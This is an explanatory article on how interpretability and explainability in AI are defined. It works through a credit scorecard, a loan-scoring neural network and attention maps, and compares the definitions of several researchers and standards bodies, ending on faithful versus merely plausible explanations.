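# Interpretable and explainable AI: how they differ, and why an attention map is not enough

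## What are black-box models, attention maps and explanations?

Explainable AI is a field that studies how to show people why an AI system produced its results. Its two main terms are *interpretable* and *explainable*. A system is interpretable if a person can understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. It is explainable if the system, or a method attached to it, gives reasons for its decisions that a person can understand. Researchers disagree about both definitions and how the two concepts are related.

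A standard example is a bank that refuses a loan after a computer program scores the application. The applicant asks why, and the law often entitles them to an answer. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to be the factors it actually considered or scored. In the European Union, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

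### A scorecard and a neural network

How hard it is to answer the applicant depends on the program. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, built a scorecard from public data on 150,000 borrowers. It uses five facts about a borrower to estimate the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, and more points mean more risk. An applicant might be 35, use 60% of the credit available on cards and similar accounts, have nine open accounts and no mortgage, and have once paid a debt more than a month late.

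| Fact | Rule | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −2 if 52 or over | 35 | 0 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 10 × the share (rounded to one decimal, at most 1.5) | 0.6 | 6 |
| Open credit lines and loans | +1 if eight or more | 9 | 1 |
| Real estate loans | −1 if any | none | 0 |
| Past late payments | +9 if any | one | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **16** |

A total of 15 to 17 points corresponds to an estimated risk of 26.8%. Suppose a lender accepts a risk of up to 10% and so refuses anyone with 10 points or more. Adding up the points shows why this applicant is refused. The late payment accounts for nine of the 16 points, and without it the total would be 7 and the estimated risk 2.8%. The scorecard also shows what would change the result. Paying off every card would bring the total down only to 10, which is still too high, but closing two accounts as well would bring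 it to 9. The EU court suggested giving people this kind of answer, about how far different data would have led to a different result.

Lenders have long valued models of this type. The FICO score, a widely used American credit score, combines five categories with fixed weights. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) lists these as 35% for repayment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) point out that when a score is a sum of the variables' effects, it is easy to show how much each variable contributed to a refusal.

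A neural network's output has no such breakdown. The network multiplies its inputs by many learned numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through a non-linear function and sends the results to another layer, which does the same. After a few layers, the effect of a late payment depends on everything else in the file, and no single parameter represents it. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of networks at the digital bank Revolut that process customers' banking events for credit scoring and other tasks. The smallest has 10 million parameters and the largest has a billion, compared with the scorecard's five coefficients. Giving an applicant a printout of all billion parameters would not help them understand the decision. The EU court likewise held that merely communicating an algorithm does not count as an intelligible explanation.

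Researchers call such a system a black box because its user cannot see, or cannot follow, how it gets from input to output. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models. Chi and Birbil's scorecard would therefore be a black box to the applicant if the lender kept the points secret. Publishing the points would solve that problem, but the network would be too complicated to understand even if it were published.

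In exchange, lenders hope to gain accuracy. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a network in live use for predicting credit defaults in one market improved AUC by 1.25% in relative terms. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. But on 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, Bücker and colleagues found that complex models did only slightly better than a 16-variable scorecard. They attributed the small difference to careful manual preparation and the simple structure of the data, and expected machine learning to have a clearer advantage on transaction records, which the newer networks use.

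A US lender that uses a more accurate model must still give reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving them. The bureau has since withdrawn the circular, which is listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the commentary on reasons is a separate text.

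### From words to an attention map

Much of the argument about explaining neural networks concerns a component called attention, which is easiest to follow in a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the steps in *Attention is not Explanation*. The program splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A part of the network called the encoder then processes the text, typically in both directions, and produces a new list for each token, called its hidden state. The hidden state also carries information about neighbouring words, so in "awful slow film" the hidden state for "film" partly reflects "awful".

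The network now has one hidden state per token and needs a single list from which to make its prediction. Attention does the merging. A small learned function gives each hidden state a score, *e*. In some tasks it does so by comparing the hidden state with a query, such as the representation of a question about the text. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

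Here exp(*e*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *e*. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together the weights add up to 1. The output of the attention step is the weighted sum of the hidden states:

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

A final layer turns *h* into a prediction. The classifiers at the centre of the debate apply attention once, while transformers, the networks behind today's language models, repeat a version of it in many layers.

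Suppose the whole review is "awful slow film" and the three scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To draw an attention map, a program shades each word according to its weight, so "awful" is deep red, "slow" pale pink and "film" almost white. Jain and Wallace print a similar map over a hostile review that their network scored at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They dispute the conclusion a reader might draw from it, that the word "waste" was largely responsible for the score.

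### Gradients and deleted words

An attention weight describes one step inside the network. Two other common measures of a word's importance start from the output.

In leave-one-out, the simpler method, a researcher deletes a word, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The gradient is a derivative that measures how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the word would affect the output. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own numbers gives saliency, an estimate of what the word actually contributed.

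The three-word review is small enough to work through by hand. We make each hidden state a single number: −2 for "awful", −1 for "slow" and 1 for "film", with negative numbers counting towards a bad review. The weighted sum h is then −1.49, and the usual last step, 1/(1 + exp(−h)), turns it into a probability of 0.18 that the review is positive. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the hidden states as the input, hold the weights fixed when taking the gradient, and assume that deleting one word doesn't change the scores or hidden states of the others.

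| Word | Attention weight | Gradient | Gradient × input | Probability after deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.665 | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.39 (up 0.20) |
| slow | 0.245 | 0.037 | −0.037 | 0.16 (down 0.02) |
| film | 0.090 | 0.014 | +0.014 | 0.15 (down 0.03) |

Every measure ranks "awful" first, but they disagree about the other words. "Slow" has nearly three times the attention weight of "film", yet deleting "film" changes the output more. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that "film" pushed the output towards a good review, but gradient × input does. In the leave-one-out test, deleting "slow" makes the output more negative, even though "slow" counts towards a bad review, because most of its attention weight goes to "awful". The gradients here are exactly proportional to the attention weights only because the example leaves out the encoder. In a real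 network, the encoder mixes the words together before attention is applied, so this proportionality no longer holds.

Neither output-based measure is a gold standard. Bastings and Filippova warn that a text with a word missing may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual, not because the word was important. Erasing words one at a time also requires running the network once per word, plus once on the original text, while a gradient requires one forward and one backward pass.

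### Two pictures with one name

A saliency map shades each word by its gradient or leave-one-out score. For a photograph, it shades pixels or patches instead. Saliency maps and attention maps look alike, and people commonly call both "heatmaps". Unfortunately, some authors also call both "attention maps".

The terms "attention" and "saliency" were mixed up well before neural networks used attention. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), by de Santana Correia and Colombini, describes Koch and Ullman's early computer model of human visual attention, which gathered the conspicuous features of a scene on a "salience map" and then picked out the most prominent region. It is safest to check which numbers the colours on a map represent. An attention map, in the strict sense, shows weights taken from inside the network, while a saliency map shows derivatives,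 or how the output changes when someone alters the input, whatever the caption calls it. The difference matters when reading experiments because evidence against one kind of map may not apply to the other.

A saliency map is also a post hoc explanation, because a method outside the model's own computation produces it after training, whereas attention weights are part of that computation. Both would give the loan applicant only a ranking of the inputs, with no account of how they combined. Bastings and Filippova concede that per-word weights are an explanation only in a very narrow sense. US credit rules accept explanations about as narrow. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The EU court's standard requires more information than a heatmap contains, including how the data were used.

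### Why attention looked like an explanation

Attention entered neural networks in 2014, through machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and they translated long sentences badly. With attention, a network could draw on different source words for each word it produced. Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced the method, also plotted the attention weights. As Bastings and Filippova note, these often matched words that were translations of each other. A bilingual reader could check the plots and see that they made sense.

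Other researchers soon applied the idea to other tasks. Jain and Wallace quote Li and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and they list half a dozen more papers with similar claims. Attention is an appealing explanation partly because the network already computes the weights, so it requires no extra computation. Each token has exactly one weight, and because the weights add up to 1, they resemble shares of responsibility. The name, which comes from psychology, adds to the appeal by making the weights sound like a record of where the model looked. These claims assume that the heavily weighted words are responsible for the output, and as far as Jain and Wallace knew in 2019, nobody had formally tested that assumption.

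## How do interpretability and explainability differ, and is one a subset of the other?

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, wrote that "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." On this view, explainable systems are a subset of interpretable ones. Other researchers treat interpretable systems as a subset of explainable ones, and some deny that either group contains the other.

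Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the word "interpretable". Some use it to describe the explanation a person receives for a decision, which makes Gilpin and colleagues' claim that explainable models are interpretable true almost by definition. Others use it to describe the mechanism that produced the decision. In that sense the claim is false, because a system can come with reasons that anyone can understand even if nobody can follow how it works.

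Both uses were already in circulation when Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) wrote *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* They searched ten years of conference papers in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for words related to explaining, interpreting and comprehending. In the neural-network papers, these words tended to appear near words about methods and algorithms, which suggested an interest in how networks turn inputs into outputs. In the language-processing papers, they tended to appear near "features" and "examples", which suggested an interest in particular decisions. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that the search was shallow, and counting neighbouring words can't establish what any one author meant, but the pattern matches the split in the definitions.

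### Mechanisms and reasons

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first presented in 2016, uses "interpretability" to cover explainability as well, and divides it into two kinds. Transparency means understanding how a model works. Post hoc interpretability means getting useful information out of a trained model, often without learning how it works.

Lipton considers transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Chi and Birbil's credit scorecard is simulatable because the applicant only has to add up five numbers, and decomposable because each number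 stands for something familiar, such as a late payment.

Simple types of model don't always pass these tests. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, but nobody could work through one with thousands of inputs by hand. If engineers have heavily processed the inputs, the individual terms may also mean nothing to a reader. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. Even a readable term can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

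Post hoc interpretations include written explanations, pictures of what a model has learned, saliency maps and comparisons with similar cases. A model might support a cancer diagnosis by showing the doctor other tumours that it treats as similar. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this sense. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an application, but nobody can inspect the computation in the officer's brain, and the process that produced the decision may differ from the one that produced the reasons.

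Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a broader definition, which later papers often quote. They call a system interpretable if it can explain something to people or present it in terms they understand. This covers both transparent models and post hoc explanations, and it leaves little room for a contrast with explainability because it defines interpretability in terms of explanation. According to Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, Doshi-Velez and Kim found a formal definition of explanation elusive.

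Doran and colleagues call a system interpretable only if its user can see, study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the input to the output. For example, an image classifier might list the objects it has detected, which the user may recognise as things often found in a factory. A system that offers neither kind of help is opaque, either because its owner keeps it secret or because inspecting it gives no insight.

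They compare this to a doctor explaining a diagnosis. The doctor can take a colleague through the technical steps from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis. With a patient, the same doctor mentions a few high-level indicators and leaves out how the tests work. The doctor is like an interpretable system to the colleague and a comprehensible one to the patient.

Doran and colleagues think neither kind of system explains anything, because both leave the user to work out the explanation, and users with different background knowledge may come to different conclusions. They reserve the term "truly explainable" for a system that does this reasoning itself and presents the result.

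Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, also ties interpretability to the model's mechanism. Leblanc treats a model as interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone, following Rudin, a critic of post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Explainability refers to methods that present information about the process that would otherwise stay hidden. By these definitions, adding an explanation to a black box doesn't make it interpretable.

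### Two official vocabularies

Official documents define the terms in two more ways. One is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. This almost reverses Leblanc's usage, because NIST attaches "explainability" to the mechanism.

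*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, gives the reasoning behind these definitions. It draws on a psychological theory that people store information in several forms at once, from exact detail to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the simplest form that makes the distinction they need. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation in Broniatowski's sense is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

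Broniatowski also describes an algorithm that recommends rejecting an applicant for a rental home. To explain the result, an analyst would name the type of model, list its coefficients, put in the applicant's data and show that the estimated chance of success fell below the threshold. To interpret it, the analyst would say that the applicant has no rental history and so looks like a financial risk. Without knowing any statistics, the applicant can act on the interpretation by building up a rental history.

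The distinction is useful but hard to apply consistently. Broniatowski later imagines a person who justifies the same rejection by pointing to the missing rental history, and he calls that a causal explanation. The same fact thus serves as both an interpretation and an explanation. NIST has announced that it is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "explainability" as an umbrella term that covers interpretability. In technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge that the field's terminology is inconsistent, and they use a single term because they want to help organisations comply with rules that use either word. They define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They add in a note that this includes helping people interpret a system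 for themselves, as well as producing explanations for them.

Interpretability is then one route to explainability. ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the structure alone is not enough, because a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, as ISO/IEC note in the March 2025 draft of the specification.

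They also separate two meanings of "black box". A closed box lets a program obtain only its outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. A scorecard with secret points is closed but not opaque, whereas a large network remains opaque even when its parameters are published.

The following table translates between the schemes.

| Scheme | Its term for a mechanism that a person can follow | Its term for understandable reasons or meaning without the mechanism |
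|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency, a kind of interpretability | Post hoc interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| Doran and colleagues | Interpretability | Comprehensibility, or true explainability if the system does the reasoning |
| Leblanc | Interpretability | Explainability |
| NIST | Explainability | Interpretability |
| ISO/IEC | Intrinsic interpretability, a kind of explainability | Explainability |

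### Gilpin and colleagues' argument

Gilpin and colleagues start from explanations and ask what makes one good enough. Their argument for the subset claim has five steps.

1. People can judge an explanation by its interpretability and by its completeness.
2. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the inside of the system simply enough, and in words meaningful enough, for the user to understand.
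3. An explanation is complete to the extent that it is accurate. The more situations in which it lets a person anticipate what the system will do, the more complete it is.
4. An explainable model needs an explanation that is both interpretable and complete.
5. Every explainable model is therefore interpretable. But a model is interpretable without being explainable if the only descriptions of it that people can understand are too incomplete.

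An explanation can easily be complete or understandable without being both. Gilpin and colleagues say that revealing all of a network's parameters and mathematical operations gives a "perfectly complete" explanation of it. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters that performs about 10 billion operations on each picture. At one operation per second, a person would need about 317 years to check a single classification. By contrast, "the bank refuses risky applicants" is easy to understand but is almost no help in predicting the bank's decisions.

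Most explanations fall somewhere in between, as the scorecard shows. Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone with 10 points or more. The full table of points is complete, because an applicant can use it to work out every decision. The shorter description "the lender refuses people who have paid late" is often right, since a late payment adds nine points. But a 60-year-old with one late payment, a mortgage, three open accounts and 30% of her revolving credit in use would score nine and get the loan. The short rule is easier to remember than the table but less complete.

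A five-line scorecard can be read in full, so it hardly needs a simplified description. A full description of a deep network is useless to a human reader, so every usable explanation leaves something out. Gilpin and colleagues therefore recommend judging an explanation method across the whole range from its simplest description to its most complete. They also want users to be able to ask for more detail, and they consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

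This view of completeness also explains their position on attention. The paper says that attention weights reveal which information passes through a network and "can serve as a form of explanation", although nobody trains the weights for that purpose. Gilpin's lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, appear to label attention "Interpretable, not complete". They also appear to say that attention can't show what information contributed to a decision or how the network could reach a different one, both of which a refused applicant would want to know. Together, the paper and the slides suggest that information can pass through a network without the attention map showing what it contributed.

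The argument has some weak points, mainly that Gilpin and colleagues use "complete" in two senses. In their introduction, they call for systems that can defend their actions, answer relevant questions and be audited. Their later definition requires only accuracy. A printout of every parameter meets that definition perfectly and would help an auditor, but it doesn't answer anyone's question. They also don't say how complete an explanation must be before the model counts as explainable, so two people could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether a particular system is explainable.

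Doran and colleagues question whether completeness is desirable. A good doctor explaining a diagnosis may build on a patient's partly mistaken ideas and leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment. This is a fair objection to demanding complete explanations for everyone. It is weaker against a system that starts with a simple account and supplies more on request, which is closer to Gilpin and colleagues' proposal. Gilpin and colleagues could accept the doctor's short answer as long as the patient knew it was simplified and could ask for the rest.

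### Does the subset claim hold?

If explainability requires interpretability plus something else, then everything explainable is interpretable, just as every red car is a car. This tells us something about AI systems only if "interpretable" means the same thing throughout.

Gilpin and colleagues begin their argument by treating interpretability and completeness as properties of an explanation, but their conclusion treats interpretability as a property of a model. This shift is justified if they call a model interpretable whenever someone can give an understandable description of it. The subset claim then holds, but the standard is low. An engineer could make any network interpretable by attaching a heatmap to it, without changing the network or making its calculations easier to follow.

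Doran and colleagues and Leblanc use "interpretable" to describe a system's mechanism. Under that definition, a system can be explainable without being interpretable, if an understandable reason is enough for explainability. For example, a bank's network might refuse a loan and print "refused because of a past late payment". The applicant would understand the reason, but neither the applicant nor the bank could follow the network's calculations. Explainable systems would therefore not be a subset of interpretable ones. Doran and colleagues say that a comprehensible system can be opaque. They wouldn't yet call the bank's system truly explainable. They propose adding automated reasoning to a comprehensible system to make it truly explainable, but the underlying model could remain opaque.

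Gilpin and colleagues might reply that the printed reason isn't a proper explanation, because step 2 requires a description of the inside of the system. This would save the subset claim, but it would also exclude methods in their own survey. The systems they class as "explanation-producing" include networks that learn from human examples to write a sentence beginning with "because". One of these networks generates the explanation after it has made its decision. Such a sentence may not describe any of the calculations inside the network.

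The mechanism-based definition is more useful here because it separates whether anyone can check how the system reached its decision from whether anyone has given the refused applicant a reason. An applicant may receive a reason that nobody can check, and the broader definition obscures this because both systems count as interpretable under it.

### The opposite claim

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) calls linear models, decision trees and similar methods "self-explainable", because users can see the basis of a decision without any extra tool. This suggests that interpretable models are a subset of explainable ones. ISO and IEC's umbrella definition implies the same, since a model with an intelligible decision process lets the right audience understand its reasons.

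This version is more plausible than Gilpin and colleagues' claim if "interpretable" refers to the mechanism. Someone who can follow every step of a scorecard can also say why it refused an applicant, and a simple program could list the largest items on the score sheet as reasons. Getting from a network's parameters to a reason takes many more steps, and nobody can check the result by adding up a column of scores.

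Doran and colleagues, however, object that rules show how a system reached a decision but not why. The scorecard gives nine points for a late payment, but a lender would have to look at the data on past borrowers to find out why it is nine and not five. Leblanc raises a related objection using Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce almost the same regression line but look very different on a graph. Someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

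Leblanc also lists facts about a model's behaviour that don't appear in the model, such as which training examples influenced it most and how a particular input would have to change to alter the result. The scorecard's points table contains everything the applicant needs to calculate that paying off every card is not enough and that closing two accounts as well would be, but it doesn't state this result. Leblanc therefore argues that explanation methods are useful even for interpretable models, and that researchers are wrong to treat the two as substitutes.

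These objections show that people can't get an answer to every question they might ask from an interpretable model. Whether the objections refute the subset claim depends on what counts as explainable. If the audience only has to be able to find the reasons for a decision, a small, readable model is explainable. If the system must output those reasons, a scorecard that prints only "16 points: refused" is not explainable, although the lender could easily add the reasons.

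The audience also has to stay the same. A scorecard may be interpretable to the analysts who built it but a black box to an applicant who isn't allowed to see the points. The analysts' understanding doesn't mean the applicant has received an explanation.

Some philosophers of science go further and count every neural network as explainable. In Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's *What is Interpretability?* (2020), an explanation is an account that connects a result to its causes, laws or mechanisms in the right way, even if people find it hard to follow. In one traditional model, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, the scientist can deduce that a steel ball will roll across a table from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. Adding premises can make a deduction harder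 to understand, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues similarly hold that making a network more complex makes it harder to understand but no less explainable.

In this theory, to interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, an analyst might reduce a network's full calculation to a short list of the factors that mattered most. Interpretation therefore always begins with an explanation, which makes explainability more basic than interpretability.

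Erasmus and colleagues agree with Gilpin and colleagues that the complete calculation explains a network's output in one sense, and that most people can't understand it. They disagree about whether to call the network explainable before someone has made the calculation understandable. Erasmus and colleagues' definition is too weak for a loan applicant, since a printout of a billion parameters would meet it.

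### Does neither contain the other?

Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022), in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, deny in their abstract that interpretability is a subset of explainability or the reverse. They describe interpretable machine learning as an effort to build transparent, "glass-box" models, and explainable AI as an effort to understand black boxes using a second model, importance scores or other statistics. This is reasonable as a description of two research programmes, since a researcher can design readable models such as scorecards, or explain neural networks with saliency maps, without doing the other.

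Interpretability and explainability can be separate research programmes even if the properties they study overlap. If a lender uses a scorecard and sends each refused applicant a letter with the main reasons, its system is both interpretable and explainable.

The body of the paper, where Namatēvs and colleagues call interpretability the broader concept, is also less clear than the abstract. They define interpretability as a person's ability to understand and trust a model's decision, which is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's usage than to the idea of a glass box. They define explainability as a person's ability to justify the cause of the "explanatory rule" behind the model's results. In their example, a network sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. The results are interpretable if a doctor can understand how the network obtained them and trusts them. Explainability adds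 detail, such as which pixels and which parts of the network were responsible. On these definitions, a network could be interpretable without being a glass box.

The definition would also be better without trust, because understanding a model can lead people to distrust it. A doctor may understand an X-ray classifier well enough to see that it relies on something irrelevant, and then stop trusting it. By Namatēvs and colleagues' definition, the classifier would become less interpretable even though the doctor understood it better.

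If interpretability means that a person can follow the mechanism, and explainability means that the person receives understandable reasons, then some models are both. A readable scorecard that comes with a letter giving reasons is both interpretable and explainable. A network that comes with a printed reason is only explainable. A readable scorecard without stated reasons is only interpretable, unless the points themselves count as reasons. It is therefore not safe to say in general that one category is a subset of the other, or that the two are separate, although the case for treating interpretable models as a subset of explainable ones is stronger than the case for the reverse.

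### One refusal, four systems

To see how the schemes differ, suppose that four lenders refuse the same 35-year-old applicant. The first uses Chi and Birbil's scorecard and publishes the points. The other three use the same neural network and publish all its parameters, also called weights. The second lender provides nothing else. The third adds a heatmap of the application form on which a past late payment is the darkest entry, and the fourth adds the sentence "refused because of a past late payment".

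The table shows how each scheme would probably classify the four systems from the applicant's point of view. None of the definitions was written for this example, so some entries require judgement.

| Scheme | Scorecard | Network with published weights | Network with a heatmap | Network with a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparent | Not transparent | Post hoc interpretable | Post hoc interpretable |
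| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable | Not interpretable | Interpretable if the applicant understands the map | Interpretable |
| Doran and colleagues | Interpretable | Opaque | Comprehensible | Comprehensible, or truly explainable if the system did the reasoning |
| Leblanc | Interpretable | Black box | Black box with an explanation | Black box with an explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Explainable | Complete, not interpretable | Interpretable, not complete | Interpretable, not complete |
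| NIST | Explainable | Explainable to specialists at most | Partly explainable | Interpretable |
| ISO/IEC | Intrinsically interpretable, so explainable | Opaque box | Opaque box, explainable if the map conveys the reasons | Opaque box, explainable |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Explainable and easy to understand | Explainable, hard to understand | Explainable, partly interpreted | Explainable, partly interpreted |

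The schemes largely agree about the scorecard, though their terms for it differ. Under all of them, publishing the weights doesn't help the applicant much. Even Erasmus and colleagues, who call the bare network explainable, would say that it must be interpreted before most people could understand it.

The entries in the heatmap column depend partly on the kind of heatmap. A saliency map fits Lipton's post hoc category directly. An attention map also reveals a small part of the mechanism, because it shows attention weights that the network uses in its calculation. The network still isn't transparent, because the applicant can't see how it produced those weights or what it did with the weighted information. Both maps would show that the late payment stood out, but not whether another applicant with a late payment would also be refused.

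The written reason is easier to understand than the heatmap, but it isn't complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense either. It leaves out how much the late payment counted and what would have outweighed it. A fuller text could be more complete, for example by adding that the network would have approved the same application without the late payment, which would let the applicant anticipate at least one other decision. Whether an explanation is a picture or text therefore doesn't determine how complete it is.

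Most of these classifications also wouldn't change if the written reason were false. Suppose the network actually refused the applicant because of recent spending patterns, and a separate program picked the late payment as a believable reason. The sentence would be just as easy to understand. It would still be a post hoc interpretation in Lipton's scheme, although Lipton warns that these can mislead, and the system would still be comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' scheme.

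The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that actually affected a particular decision, from a justification, which gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation may express either. For example, a past late payment could justify refusing credit even if the network had ignored it, and citing it would still count as an explanation under the draft. It would not satisfy the US credit rules, which require lenders to disclose the factors they actually considered or scored.

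## What makes an explanation accurate and understandable?

An explanation can give a good reason for a decision and still be wrong about how the system reached it. Researchers therefore judge plausibility and faithfulness separately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. If a bank's letter gives a late payment as the reason for a decision, but the bank's network actually relied on spending patterns, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of the network's parameters would be faithful, but people wouldn't find it convincing.

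### Why a convincing explanation can mislead

Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns to write similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the calculations of the model it is supposed to explain.

They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that cites earlier convictions, when the program actually relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge would have no reason to look further, whereas an obviously bad explanation would at least have put the judge on guard.

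Researchers cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user who learned to reverse the answer whenever punctuation was highlighted would get all 100 right, even though the heatmap contains no information about how the model reached its answers.

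They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. That is right for large networks but too broad as a general rule. An auditor with Chi and Birbil's credit scorecard can easily check a stated reason against the points, although nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

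With a network, researchers can't observe the reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness depends on some assumption about it. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature:

- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** If two models always give the same outputs, they must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This is doubtful. One program could add up the scorecard's points and another could look up each applicant in a stored list of results. They would agree on everyone and work in entirely different ways.
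- **Similar cases, similar reasoning.** If a trivial change to the input leaves the decision alone but transforms the explanation, the explanation is suspect.
- **Separate contributions.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Heatmaps depend on this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse. It fails for a phrase as short as "not good", where "not" reverses the effect of "good".

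Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to show that particular methods are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input, and to decide whether it is faithful enough to be useful. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, like completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' account.

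One existing graded measure, fidelity, applies to explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as a short list of rules. It is the share of the model's decisions that the rules reproduce. Rules that matched a network on 940 out of 1,000 applications would have a fidelity of 94%. They would predict the network's decisions well, but they would show how it makes them only if we accepted the first assumption.

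### What people want to know

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who asked for it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

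Miller's most important finding is that when people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers call this alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, but whether an answer is good depends on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

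The scorecard shows how much the foil matters. The 35-year-old applicant has 16 points, and the lender refuses anyone with 10 or more. She might ask why it refused her this year when it would have accepted her last year, before she paid a debt late. The answer is the late payment, which added nine points. She might instead ask why it accepted her 60-year-old neighbour, who also paid late but scored nine. The late payment can't explain that difference, because both of them have one. The seven-point gap comes from her heavier use of credit (three points), age (two), larger number of accounts (one) and lack of a mortgage (one). Both answers are faithful to how the scorecard produced her refusal.

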